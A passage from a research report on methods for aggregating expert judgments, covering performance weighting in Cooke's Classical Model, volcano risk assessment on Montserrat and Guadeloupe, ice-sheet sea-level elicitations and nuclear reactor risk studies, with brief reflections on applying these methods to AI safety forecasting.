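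They applied this test to 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, which were generally better funded and documented than the earlier ones. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies in-sample and in 26 out-of-sample. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win in 26 or more studies about one time in a thousand. Its combined score, which is statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness, was on average 3.4 times equal weighting's in-sample but only 1.4 times out-of-sample.

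In-sample results also did not reliably predict which method would do better out-of-sample in an individual study. In the study labelled "San Diego", performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in-sample but less than half as well out-of-sample. "Nebraska" was the only study where performance weighting scored lower in-sample, yet it scored higher there out-of-sample.

Cooke and colleagues extended the test to their 49 studies, which contained 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting out of sample in 42 of them, and its combined score was on average 1.63 times as high. If the methods were equally good, the chance of performance weighting scoring higher in 42 or more studies would be less than one in five million.

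This is strong evidence that experts who do well on some of a study's calibration questions tend to do well on the others, but weaker evidence for any particular set of weights. One of the 49 studies, on ice sheets, had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the choice. Cooke and colleagues accept that the test validates the method of weighting but not a specific combination.

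### Narrower ranges, slightly worse calibration

Performance weighting did better than equal weighting because it was more informative, not because it was better calibrated. Its mean out-of-sample statistical accuracy in the 49 studies was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5 on this measure. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, performance weighting was about twice as informative as equal weighting, which corresponds roughly to 90% ranges half as wide.

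Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision. If a funder's ranges for two research programmes are so wide that they overlap almost completely, she may accept slightly worse calibration in return for narrower ranges. A regulator deciding how much protection to require against a catastrophe may prefer the wider ranges, because a surprise would do so much harm. The combined score treats a doubling of informativeness as fully offsetting a halving of statistical accuracy, and decision-makers have no general reason to accept that trade-off.

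Specialists disagree about whether informativeness matters more than calibration. Winkler (2015), in *Equal Versus Differential Weighting in Combining Forecasts*, considers informativeness more important in most cases. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, reply that confidence is valuable only when it comes with good calibration. In a forecasting tournament, they found no significant correlation (at the 5% level) between how narrow people's ranges were and how accurate or well calibrated they were.

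### How much do weights improve a single best estimate?

For decision-makers who want only one number, an analyst can combine the experts' full distributions and take the median of the result. Cooke and colleagues report that this improves estimates by 65% with performance weights and by 46% with equal weights. Both figures are relative to averaging the experts' medians, so the 65% is not the benefit of performance weighting over equal weighting.

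Performance weighting typically cut the error of the averaged medians by about 39%, although the paper describes this as a 65% reduction. For each of 570 questions, the analysts divided the error of the averaged medians by the error of each weighting method, then took the geometric mean of these ratios. The result for performance weighting was 1.65, so its error was typically 1/1.65, or about 61%, of the averaged medians' error. The ratio for equal weighting was 1.46, which is a cut of about 32%. Moving from equal to performance weights therefore cut the remaining error by only about 12% (1.46/1.65 ≈ 0.88). Most of the gain came from combining distributions instead of medians, which requires no calibration questions.

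*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examines why averaging experts' medians works so badly. Cooke analysed 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels, measuring each error as a multiple of the true value. As he included more forecasts, larger errors kept appearing and raising the average error. Such a distribution is called fat-tailed, and the average of a sample from it may never stabilise. Adding experts can therefore make the average of their medians worse, because a larger panel is more likely to include a wildly wrong answer. The problem is smaller for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, but experts' estimates of very small probabilities can still differ by orders of magnitude.

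In the 49 studies, the average error was 1,472 times the true value for averaged medians, 3.8 times for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. A handful of bad forecasts could account for much of the difference between the last two figures, because they are averages of fat-tailed errors. The 12% figure is more reliable because it comes from a geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to outliers.

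*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) adds simulations and advises analysts never to average point forecasts. It finds that when experts give full distributions, larger and more diverse panels are more statistically accurate, and performance weighting improves the results further. The corresponding relationships in the 2025 analysis were weak, so they are not a strong reason to enlarge a panel.

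### Are the differences between experts real?

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is difficult to construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Their argument applies to any scheme that imposes weights on experts, not only to the Classical Model. Cooke (2015) replied that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had made no use of the extensive public data on experts' performance. They responded in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), arguing in the subtitle that only experimental evidence will settle the matter. This demand is reasonable because the Delft studies were set up to inform decisions, and the comparisons based on them all reuse answers that experts gave for that purpose.

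Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of Bolger and Rowe's doubts about calibration questions but rejected their view that policymakers need a single combined answer. A funder who follows Morgan and looks at each expert's answers separately still has to decide whom to believe when the answers conflict. Hanea and colleagues argue that past performance can help her judge whether an outlier deserves attention.

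In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested what they call the Random Expert Hypothesis, that differences in experts' scores are just noise. If so, it should not matter which expert gave which answer. For each of 44 studies, they created 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly reassigning the real experts' answers to each question among imaginary experts. One imaginary expert might get the first question's answer from one real expert and the second question's from another. If the hypothesis is true, the real panel should look like a typical scrambled one.

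Experts A and B scored 0.83 and 0.0001 on ten questions, an average of about 0.42. The true answer fell outside A's 90% range twice and outside B's seven times. If a computer scrambled their answers, each imaginary expert would typically have four or five misses and score about 0.1 or less. Scrambling would therefore lower the average, because neither imaginary expert would be consistently good.

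Cooke and colleagues repeated the test on the 49 studies. In 42 of them, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than the median scrambled panel's. In 20, it was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. The team estimates that the hypothesis may still be true in about a fifth of the studies.

Equal weighting can do better than performance weighting even if experts differ consistently. This can happen when ten questions are too few to identify the best experts, or when the experts' errors tend to cancel out. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that equal weighting cannot be as good if the Random Expert Hypothesis is false.

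The test shows that some people consistently do better than others on a study's calibration questions, but not that they do better on the target questions or know more. An expert could score well on statistical accuracy just by habitually giving wide ranges, and Marti and her co-authors did not consider informativeness. The later test also rejected the hypothesis for the combined score, but statistical accuracy largely determines that score. Questions whose answers share a cause, such as a worldwide surge in terrorism, are another problem, because an expert who foresaw the surge will look consistently skilled because of one good judgment.

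### Evidence from other researchers

Much of the favourable evidence comes from the method's developer, Cooke, and his collaborators. Cooke co-wrote the analyses of 33, 44 and 49 studies, and Mazzuchi co-wrote the last two and the 2014 analysis with Eggstaff. The data are public, so critics can check the results, but different teams' software has produced different numbers. Colson and Cooke state that only their cross-validation program exactly reproduces the results of the standard software for the Classical Model. Their program is a corrected version of Eggstaff's, which contained minor errors when he and his colleagues published their results.

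Researchers using the IDEA protocol have found modest gains. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied the Classical Model to 13 questions from the Great Barrier Reef exercise, answered by 58 experts in eight groups. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.60 with item-specific weights and an optimised cut-off. Median statistical accuracy was the same, so the gain came from informativeness. In some groups, the performance-weighted best estimates were less accurate than those of the group's median member. The comparison was also in-sample, so it probably overstates the benefit. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting is not guaranteed to improve results in any given case. As in Cooke's data, the choice of what to average mattered more than the weights. When the analysts averaged the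 experts' limits instead of their distributions, the median score was only 0.14.

Hanea and colleagues used data from the geopolitical forecasting tournament in which they had tested IDEA. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 yes-or-no questions, usually in groups of about ten. From the third year on, the organisers put the previous year's best performers into a "super-group" without telling them. The super-group was more accurate than the other groups in both years, but the difference was not statistically significant in the year for which the paper gives details. Weighting the super-group's members by performance made it slightly more accurate still, but again not significantly. Performance weights had less room to help here because the members had all done well already and differed less from one another, although testing the weights on the same data used to set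 them made an improvement easier to find.

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the tournament, provides stronger support from outside Cooke's circle. From thousands of participants, it selected a small group of superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy. Colson and Cooke note that this amounts to giving 98% of the participants zero weight. But the project could choose from far more people than an expert panel contains, and it tracked them over many questions. A study with 12 experts and ten calibration questions has much less data for setting weights.

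### Does discussion improve accuracy?

In the same tournament, Hanea and colleagues compared participants' answers before and after discussion. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Most of the participants whose scores changed became more accurate, and participants generally gave narrower ranges the second time. The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

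Participants who wrote more comments and shared or viewed more resources had significantly better scores. Discussion may help, or conscientious people may both take part more and forecast better. Activity was not significantly related to the width of people's ranges. Hanea and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident from seeing one another's answers rather than from the discussion itself, in which case a group could become more confident without learning anything.

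The evidence favours letting experts talk before they give their final answers. Hanea and colleagues report that answers within groups were about as correlated after discussion as before. Some researchers worry that discussion makes experts' errors more alike, which would reduce the benefit of averaging. The Good Judgment Project also found that structured discussion improved its forecasts. Neither team tested discussion among people with status or funding at stake.

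### Weighting by contribution or coherence

An expert can be inaccurate and still improve the average. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100, two experts say 120, and a third says 70. The third is the furthest from the truth, but including her moves the average from 120 to about 103. Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore weight people by how much more accurate the group has been with them than without them, and drop those who made it less accurate. They tested this method on 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, and it did better than both equal weighting and weighting by individual accuracy. The method needs a track record, as the Classical Model does, and a small panel with ten questions would give only a rough estimate of each person's contribution.

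Weighting by coherence doesn't require any known answers, because the analyst only checks whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another. An expert who gives a 70% chance that a law will pass and a 50% chance that it won't gets less weight. Coherence is a weaker check than calibration, because an expert's probabilities can be consistent and still wrong. In *Performance-Weighted Aggregation*, Collins, Mandel and Budescu (2023) review weighting by past performance, by performance on related tasks and by coherence. They conclude that each has proven useful but has drawbacks, and that a simple average is often enough to improve accuracy.

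### When is weighting worth the trouble?

Colson and Cooke found that the quality of a study's best experts was the strongest predictor of how well performance weights did out of sample. The number of experts, the number of calibration questions and whether the experts met as a group made no significant difference. The table shows the out-of-sample combined score for performance weighting divided by the score for equal weighting.

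| Condition | Ratio if true | Ratio if false | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert's statistical accuracy is above 0.05 | 1.54 | 1.14 | Colson and Cooke, 33 studies |
| Second-best expert's is above 0.05 | 1.64 | 1.17 | Colson and Cooke, 33 studies |
| Best expert's statistical accuracy is above 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | Cooke and colleagues, 49 studies |
| The best expert gets all the weight | 2.0 | 1.4 | Cooke and colleagues, 49 studies |

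Weighting experts by performance helps most when at least one expert on the panel is clearly well calibrated, and particularly when that expert gets nearly all the weight. If every expert is overconfident, there is no well-calibrated expert to favor, and equal weighting has an advantage because it gives wider ranges.

Organisers can't tell beforehand whether their panel includes such an expert. In the reef exercise, some individuals did better than their group's average, but Hemming and colleagues could not have identified them by experience, peer recommendation or self-rating. Organisers need calibration questions to find out, and once they have the answers, comparing performance weighting with equal weighting takes little extra work. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weighting may be better when performance weighting wins in-sample but not out-of-sample. Organisers should commit to a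 rule like this before they see the answers to the target questions, so that nobody can choose the weights that give a convenient result.

The main difficulty is finding test questions. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef whose answers they could obtain within three to six months, even though the reef is heavily monitored. A panel on alignment research would also face the problem that skill at answering such short-term questions may not carry over to judgments about long-run risk.

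## How have volcanology and climate science used structured elicitation?

Volcanologists first used the Classical Model in an emergency in 1995, partly because an earlier crisis had gone badly. In 1976 La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began erupting explosively. Scientists quarrelled in public over whether a deadly eruption was coming, and the authorities evacuated about 70,000 people for four to six months. One report described fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant that new magma was near the surface. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, recount that the report was mistaken. No large eruption followed and nobody died, but the evacuation made the 1976 eruption one of the costliest of the twentieth century.

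*Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) reports that volcanology lost much of its credibility because of the quarrel. In the early 1990s Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed that scientists use a formal procedure in the next crisis. They suggested the Classical Model, which was then used to assess risks in the European space programme.

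### Montserrat

The next crisis began in July 1995 on Montserrat, a small British island in the Caribbean, when the Soufrière Hills volcano erupted after some 400 years of quiet. The eruption built domes of sticky lava that repeatedly collapsed and released pyroclastic flows, avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. Over the following years it destroyed the main town, Plymouth, and by 2014 the island's population had fallen from about 12,000 to about 4,000.

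The scientists at the island's new observatory had good instruments but disagreed about what the volcano would do. In the first weeks they hurriedly wrote a few calibration questions, such as what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide and what the published cost of a well-known evacuation was. Aspinall says the questions were meant to test judgment about hazards, not scholarship. Over the next decade more than 70 people answered them, including local technicians and visiting scientists. He thinks people in an ordinary hierarchy would have ignored the technicians, although some of them knew the eruption better than the visitors did.

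The team organised its forecasts as an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is something the volcano might do next. The experts gave each branch a probability. They judged, for example, how likely the unrest was to lead to an eruption, how likely the eruption was to start with a dome or with an explosion, and how likely flows were to stay in one valley or reach other parts of the island. The procedure was quick enough for an emergency. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) note in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* that a session in 1995 or 1996 could take about an hour, including calibration, plus another hour to process the answers. Aspinall (2005) said in *Performance-based expert judgement*, a lecture to earthquake engineers, that the team also used elicitation to set public alert levels.

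On Montserrat, the standard formula would have given the highest-weighted person 48,000 times the weight of the lowest. Aspinall deliberately made the weights less unequal by multiplying 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) by a fraction, called the calibration power, before converting it to a p-value. With a power of one-third, ten questions count as about three. Experts A and B from the earlier example would then have statistical accuracy scores of about 0.96 and 0.07 instead of 0.83 and 0.0001, so A's score would be 13 times B's instead of about 8,000 times. On Montserrat, the adjustment cut the ratio of highest to lowest weight to 27.

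This made the combined ranges wider, because people with low scores kept some influence. Aspinall thought the wider ranges represented the scientific uncertainty more fairly, and found that participants were more willing to accept weights that were closer to equal. Montserrat is therefore a test of a mild form of performance weighting, not of the version that gives one or two experts all the weight.

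### From probabilities to advice

On 25 June 1997 a dome collapse sent a pyroclastic flow into the exclusion zone and killed 19 people. That December, a Risk Assessment Panel carried out the first comprehensive risk assessment for the island. Volcanologists from the Caribbean, Britain and the United States discussed each question, then answered it individually. If their answers diverged widely, they could discuss the question again and give new answers.

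The discussion gave everyone the same background evidence. For instance, before estimating how much longer the eruption would last, the panel could consider that 167 historic dome eruptions had lasted five years on average, and that those at other Caribbean volcanoes had lasted two to four years. The comparison was useful, but this eruption proved unusually long. In *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, Wadge, Voight and colleagues list five phases of lava extrusion, the last of which ended in February 2010.

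After 1997 the panel updated its assessment whenever the volcano's activity changed significantly. A Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the UK government took over in 2003 and usually met every six months. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes its method. At each meeting the experts considered roughly 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large explosion, a major dome collapse or a sideways blast, and usually estimated the probability of each over the next year. They drew on the observatory's latest data, computer models and the behaviour of similar volcanoes. An assessment was valid only until the next significant event, which would change the conditions the experts had assumed.

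The committee then used the weighted probabilities in a computer simulation of casualties. In each run, the program drew values from the experts' distributions, simulated which hazards occurred and which areas they reached, and estimated how many of the people living there would die. Repeating this many times gave the probability of at least one death, at least ten deaths, and so on. By changing where people lived in the simulation, the committee could estimate how much a larger evacuation zone would reduce the risk. In May 2003, for example, it gave officials one curve of these probabilities for the existing zone and another for an extended one.

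Officials also received the annual risk of death for a resident of each area, with everyday risks alongside for comparison, and the added risk for people who worked near the volcano. The committee published a four- or five-page summary and a full technical report within a few weeks of each meeting.

It is unclear how far this advice changed decisions. Aspinall and Wadge concede that few if any changes to the zone boundaries can be traced directly to specific committee advice, though most were consistent with it. The observatory, which gave day-to-day advice, recommended changes to the hazard level, and the authorities never formally told the committee why they had moved a boundary. Montserrat also had no agreed standard for how much volcanic risk was tolerable. Even so, several later flows travelled further towards populated areas and could easily have killed people if officials had not updated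 the access restrictions. Aspinall and Wadge report no deaths from the volcano between June 1997 and the time they wrote.

### How accurate were the Montserrat forecasts?

The committee made forecasts over a long period, so they could be checked against what happened. In the lecture *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall (2013) scored 110 of them using the Brier skill score, which is positive when a forecast has a smaller squared error than a baseline forecast. The experts beat the baseline on 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%), and on 61 of the 75 that concerned life-threatening events (81%, although both the lecture and Aspinall's later chapter with Wadge give 83%).

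In one typical question, experts estimated the probability that the next significant development within a year would be renewed lava extrusion. Their combined answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. The squared error would be 0.34² ≈ 0.12 if extrusion did not come next and 0.66² ≈ 0.44 if it did. A baseline forecast of 50% would have an error of 0.25 in either case, so the experts would beat it just by being on the right side of 50%. Aspinall and Wadge describe their baseline only as "uninformed", so it is hard to know how impressive the 76% is.

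The forecasts were not independent either. The committee asked similar questions about the same volcano every few months, so one correct view of its behaviour could produce many successful forecasts. Some of the failures on life-threatening scenarios came from caution, which is less worrying than underestimating the danger. Aspinall and Wadge add that no event had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size they had allowed for.

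The results are good evidence that the committee knew something useful about the volcano, but they don't show that weighting the experts helped, because the scorecard doesn't compare the weighted forecasts with a simple average. Aspinall also helped run the process he was evaluating.

### Later volcano studies

Hincks and colleagues re-examined the 1976 Guadeloupe crisis to see what the authorities would have learned from a formal analysis. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links hidden states, such as rising magma, to observable signs, such as earthquakes. Experts estimate how likely each sign is if the hidden state is present and if it is absent. A computer then uses these estimates to calculate the probability of an eruption from the observed signs.

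Seven experts met in Bristol in November 2007 and answered 62 questions of this kind. The organisers weighted them equally because the group was small and its specialisms varied. Given the evidence available on 31 August 1976, the network gave a probability of about 0.5 for no eruption in the next three months and about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption or blast. The evidence therefore supported neither the scientists who were sure an eruption was coming nor those who were sure it wasn't, and it made the evacuation defensible. The experts knew how the crisis had ended, though, so hindsight may have affected their answers.

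The network also showed that shallow earthquakes were the most informative observations for judging the chance of an eruption, while the ground-tilt and sulphur dioxide measurements of the time added little. A ranking like this suggests where to spend money on monitoring. The facilitator's notes, *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis* (2007), record sharp disagreements behind some of the inputs, including a question about tilt measurements on which the combined central estimate matched no expert's view.

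Piton de la Fournaise, on the French island of La Réunion, usually erupts inside an uninhabited crater, and the local observatory had very little experience with eruptions in populated areas. In April 2021, Tadini, Harris and colleagues ran an exercise about such an eruption, which they report in *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (2022). Over two hours on Zoom, 28 experts in nine countries answered 16 calibration questions and then 12 target questions. The target questions came in four batches, each with a bulletin about the imaginary crisis and a 20-minute deadline.

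Optimising the cut-off would have given all the weight to two experts, so the organisers lowered it to 0.01, which gave weight to eight. They also dropped one calibration question because the answers were so scattered. Removing faulty questions is normal practice, but it gives the analysts some control over who gets weight, especially if they have already seen the answers.

The clearest disagreement was over whether an eruption would start within six hours. The scientists' weighted answers clustered around 90%, and the civil protection group's around 20%. The combined median was 41%, with a 90% range from 6% to 90%. An official who saw only the median would have missed this disagreement between the people advising on the hazard and those managing the response. The civil protection group had just four members, one of them a retired journalist, so the exercise doesn't show that the two professions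 generally differ this much. Tadini and colleagues also found that leaving out the two best-scoring experts would have changed the shape of the combined answers.

Bevilacqua, de' Michieli Vitturi and colleagues (2025), in *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece*, used the Classical Model to assess a volcanic field in the Aegean Sea. In two workshops, 15 specialists answered 64 target questions about the field's 1650 eruption and possible future ones. The study's main methodological result was a "conformity score", which ranks questions by how much the experts agree. Officials can use it to see which estimates the whole panel supports and where there may be major gaps in knowledge, although a panel can agree and still be wrong.

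### Ice sheets and sea-level rise

The Montserrat forecasts looked at most a year ahead, but climate scientists have used the same method for outcomes decades away. How much ice the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will lose is one of the largest uncertainties about future sea levels, because models don't reliably capture how quickly large masses of ice can slide into the ocean or break up.

Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, asked glaciologists how much each ice sheet would contribute to sea level rise. Ten experts answered 11 calibration questions, according to the data that Colson and Cooke later analysed. The combined estimate of the ice sheets' total contribution by 2100 had a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm. Adding other causes, such as the expansion of warming seawater, gave a real chance of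 a rise of more than a metre.

De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that the 84 cm figure hid strong disagreement among the experts. It also depended on assumptions the experts had not supplied, such as the shape of the distribution fitted to their answers. They reanalysed the same data with a method that was less sensitive to outliers and showed the disagreement, and obtained a high-end estimate of 53 cm, with an interquartile range of 38 to 77 cm across experts.

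Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended the original analysis in a published reply and examined the alternative method further. A good argument for their position is that an outlying expert may be the one who understands the danger. Calibration questions give some evidence about whether to listen to her, and a method that only reduces the influence of outliers ignores that evidence. But the critics were right that the 95th percentile is fragile. Experts supply only three percentiles, so the analyst's assumptions matter most in the tails, and a coastal planner may care more about the tail than about the median. Seeing both 53 cm and 84 cm would give the planner a better idea of the uncertainty than seeing either figure alone.

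Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise with a larger panel in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They held workshops in the United States and Europe with 22 experts and used 16 calibration questions. The experts gave separate answers for two levels of warming, to keep their views about ice separate from their views about future emissions.

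| Study and scenario | Median ice-sheet contribution by 2100 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Bamber and Aspinall, 2013 | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019, 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019, 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile was about 3.5 times the median, and adding the other causes of sea-level rise raised it above two metres. For 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres. Bamber and colleagues concluded that experts had become less certain since the previous major climate assessment because research had revealed more ways the ice might become unstable. Funders should therefore not assume good research will always narrow experts' ranges.

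The team also asked how strongly losses from the different ice sheets were linked. If warm conditions speed up losses in both Greenland and West Antarctica, very bad outcomes will tend to occur together. Allowing for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

The re-analysis by Cooke and colleagues showed that the experts' weights depended heavily on the choice of calibration questions, so these tails are less secure than one might expect from the number of experts.

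The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, used the 2019 results cautiously in its sixth assessment. Its main 2021 projection for very high emissions was a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, relative to 1995–2014, and did not rely on the elicitation. The IPCC used the experts' answers in a separate "low confidence" projection, together with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. On this basis it warned that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. Planners who can tolerate some risk can use the main range, while someone designing a flood barrier for a large city has reason to consider the higher figure.

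### Tipping points without performance weights

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists about five possible tipping points in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, including the collapse of a major Atlantic current, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest and the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. The scientists gave a range of probabilities for each event at different levels of warming, and the team did not weight their answers by performance on calibration questions.

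The answers varied widely. To reach a conclusion that would hold despite the disagreement, the team calculated a cautious lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events. The bound was 16% for warming of 2°C to 4°C above the 2000 level, and 56% for more than 4°C.

A lower bound of this kind can be enough for a decision. If a policy is worthwhile at a 16% risk, officials don't need to settle whether the true figure is 20% or 60%. But the study doesn't test whether the scientists' probabilities are reliable. If they all exaggerate the danger, the lower bound will be too high. Calibration questions might have exposed such a bias, but only if it also affected the scientists' answers about known facts.

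Some climate scientists reject expert elicitation altogether. In his 2013 lecture, Aspinall quotes a survey on rapid climate change by Arnell, Tompkins and colleagues (2005). Many of the scientists invited refused to take part, often because they preferred to wait for better model simulations. Refusals can bias the results if the scientists most doubtful about giving probabilities also hold different views about the risk.

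### What made these cases workable?

Montserrat had three advantages: experts forecast similar events repeatedly, many of the quantities were measurable, and the field had enough known facts for calibration questions. The ice-sheet studies lacked only the repeated forecasts, since nobody can yet compare their answers with the sea level in 2100.

AI safety researchers could make repeated forecasts too. Every six months, a panel could estimate how many serious incidents companies will report or how often testers will get past a new model's safeguards. These forecasts would be harder to compare over time than those on Montserrat, where the committee deliberately used the same method from 1997 onwards. AI models and the ways people use them change so quickly that a question may not be worth repeating a year later.

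Researchers can measure some of the relevant quantities, such as how often a monitoring system catches a model that has been told to sabotage a task, much as volcanologists can measure the flow of lava. But there is no agreed unit for how well aligned a model is with its developers' intentions, and a good test result may not carry over to a more capable model that can recognise the test.

AI safety also has plenty of facts for calibration questions about AI capabilities, incidents and published experiments, but far fewer about what prevents disasters. Volcanologists could compare Montserrat with 167 earlier dome eruptions, while AI safety researchers have no past cases of a lasting loss of human control to study. Good target questions also take time to write. Tadini and colleagues spent 12 months preparing their exercise, partly because of the pandemic, and found that writing the target questions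 was the slowest part.

Calibration questions also can't protect a panel from a false assumption in the target questions. Aspinall's lecture describes an elicitation that used calibration questions to test experts on XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. The experts' weighted estimate was that about one in 279 Americans carried the virus, with a range from one in 12 to one in 305,500. Later research showed that XMRV had originated in a laboratory and that the apparent human infections came from contaminated samples. An AI safety panel could make a similar mistake if, for example, every question assumed that dangerous systems would resemble today's chatbots.

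The largest difference is in how the Montserrat committee estimated the effect of an intervention. It asked volcanologists what the volcano might do, then used maps and census data to work out who would be in the way, rather than asking them how many lives a larger evacuation zone would save. AI safety has no comparable model of how a research programme or a reporting rule would change the chance of catastrophe, so experts would have to estimate many of the links between the intervention and the harm. Some of those links depend on the responses of companies and governments, which, unlike a volcano, may change their behaviour because of the forecast.

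## How has expert judgment been used to estimate and reduce nuclear risk?

Reactor engineers can model most of the steps from a failed valve to deaths outside the plant. Like the Montserrat committee, they have needed experts mainly to supply numbers missing from the model. Nobody has a comparable model of how a nuclear war would start, so researchers who want to know which policies would make one less likely have asked experts to estimate each policy's effect directly. A funder choosing between AI safety projects is in a situation more like the researchers' than the engineers'.

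### Reactor accidents

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed the first study of the likelihood of severe accidents at commercial reactors and the harm they would do. It concluded that core meltdowns were more likely than people had believed but would cause less harm outside the plant. A review committee criticised the study in 1978, and one of the main complaints was that it did not properly estimate its own uncertainty. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, both major investigations recommended that the NRC use this kind of analysis more.

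The follow-up study, NUREG-1150, assessed five American plants of different designs. Its first draft, in 1987, drew about 800 pages of comments. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, by the designers of the study's elicitation procedure, says they developed it in response to the 1978 criticisms and a second committee's comments on the draft. The final version followed in 1990, and the NRC advised people to stop using the first draft's results.

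The analysts modelled each accident in stages: how often faults would damage the reactor core, whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape, and how that material would affect people nearby. They took a question to an expert panel only if the uncertainty was large, the answer mattered to the overall risk and there were no widely accepted data. Seven panels considered these questions, each with 3 to 10 people drawn from the nuclear industry, the regulator and its contractors, and universities.

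Each panel had training in stating probabilities and practised on almanac questions with known answers. It then heard presentations on the evidence, often over several days, and could add or drop questions. The experts had one to four months to do their own analysis. The organisers encouraged them to break each question into parts, because earlier research had found that this improves judgments. At a final meeting the experts explained their methods to one another but kept their numbers private, so that nobody would shift towards the group. Each expert then gave her judgments privately to two analysts, one trained in elicitation and one who knew the technical subject. The project averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, regardless of how they had done on the almanac questions.

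As on Montserrat, a computer simulation combined these distributions. It produced a range for the risk from each plant. A specialist in how molten fuel reacts with concrete could contribute without having a view on evacuation.

The ranges cover only the uncertainties the analysts included. The NRC listed several things such models handle badly, including sabotage, some kinds of human error, and how seriously a plant's managers take safety.

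### Asking only about things people could measure

The NRC did not have time to analyse the uncertainty in the last stage of the model, which covers how radioactive material spreads and harms people. It did that analysis in the 1990s jointly with the European Commission, because each had its own computer program for calculating the consequences of an accident. The two organisations set up expert panels on subjects such as how a plume disperses, how radioactive material moves through the food chain, and how radiation affects health.

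The organisers asked experts only about quantities that somebody could in principle measure. The programs describe a spreading plume with abstract parameters that some experts might have thought meaningless, so the organisers described a release and the weather, and asked what concentration an instrument would record at a given distance downwind. Analysts then worked backwards from the experts' answers to parameter values that would reproduce them, a technique called probabilistic inversion.

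An expert who rejects the program's assumptions can still answer this kind of question. Calibration questions are also easier to find, because researchers have released harmless tracer gases and measured where they went. The Delft database, which Cooke and Goossens used in the debate over performance weighting, includes several of these panels.

### Earthquakes and the SSHAC process

For earthquakes, NUREG-1150 used two sets of estimates, one prepared by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the NRC and the other by the electricity industry's research institute. Both projects had relied heavily on expert judgment about sites east of the Rocky Mountains, yet their results differed widely. The NRC reported results for both and called both methods "fundamentally sound", which left unsettled how strong an earthquake a plant should be able to withstand.

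The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the industry institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to resolve the disagreement between the two projects. In its 1997 report, the committee attributed much of that disagreement to how the projects had used their experts rather than to the science. Its remedy, now known as the SSHAC process, is still the standard approach for nuclear sites in the United States.

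The process aims to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of views that the informed technical community would hold if all its members had studied the evidence. In the most elaborate version, some specialists argue for their own models. Others act as evaluators, who have to put their own preferences aside and judge how much support each model deserves. A peer review panel follows the work throughout. The evaluators normally have equal weight, but the person who integrates their judgments can change the weights. The committee gave the example of a panel of five with one outlier, whose view might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if hardly anyone else in the field shares it.

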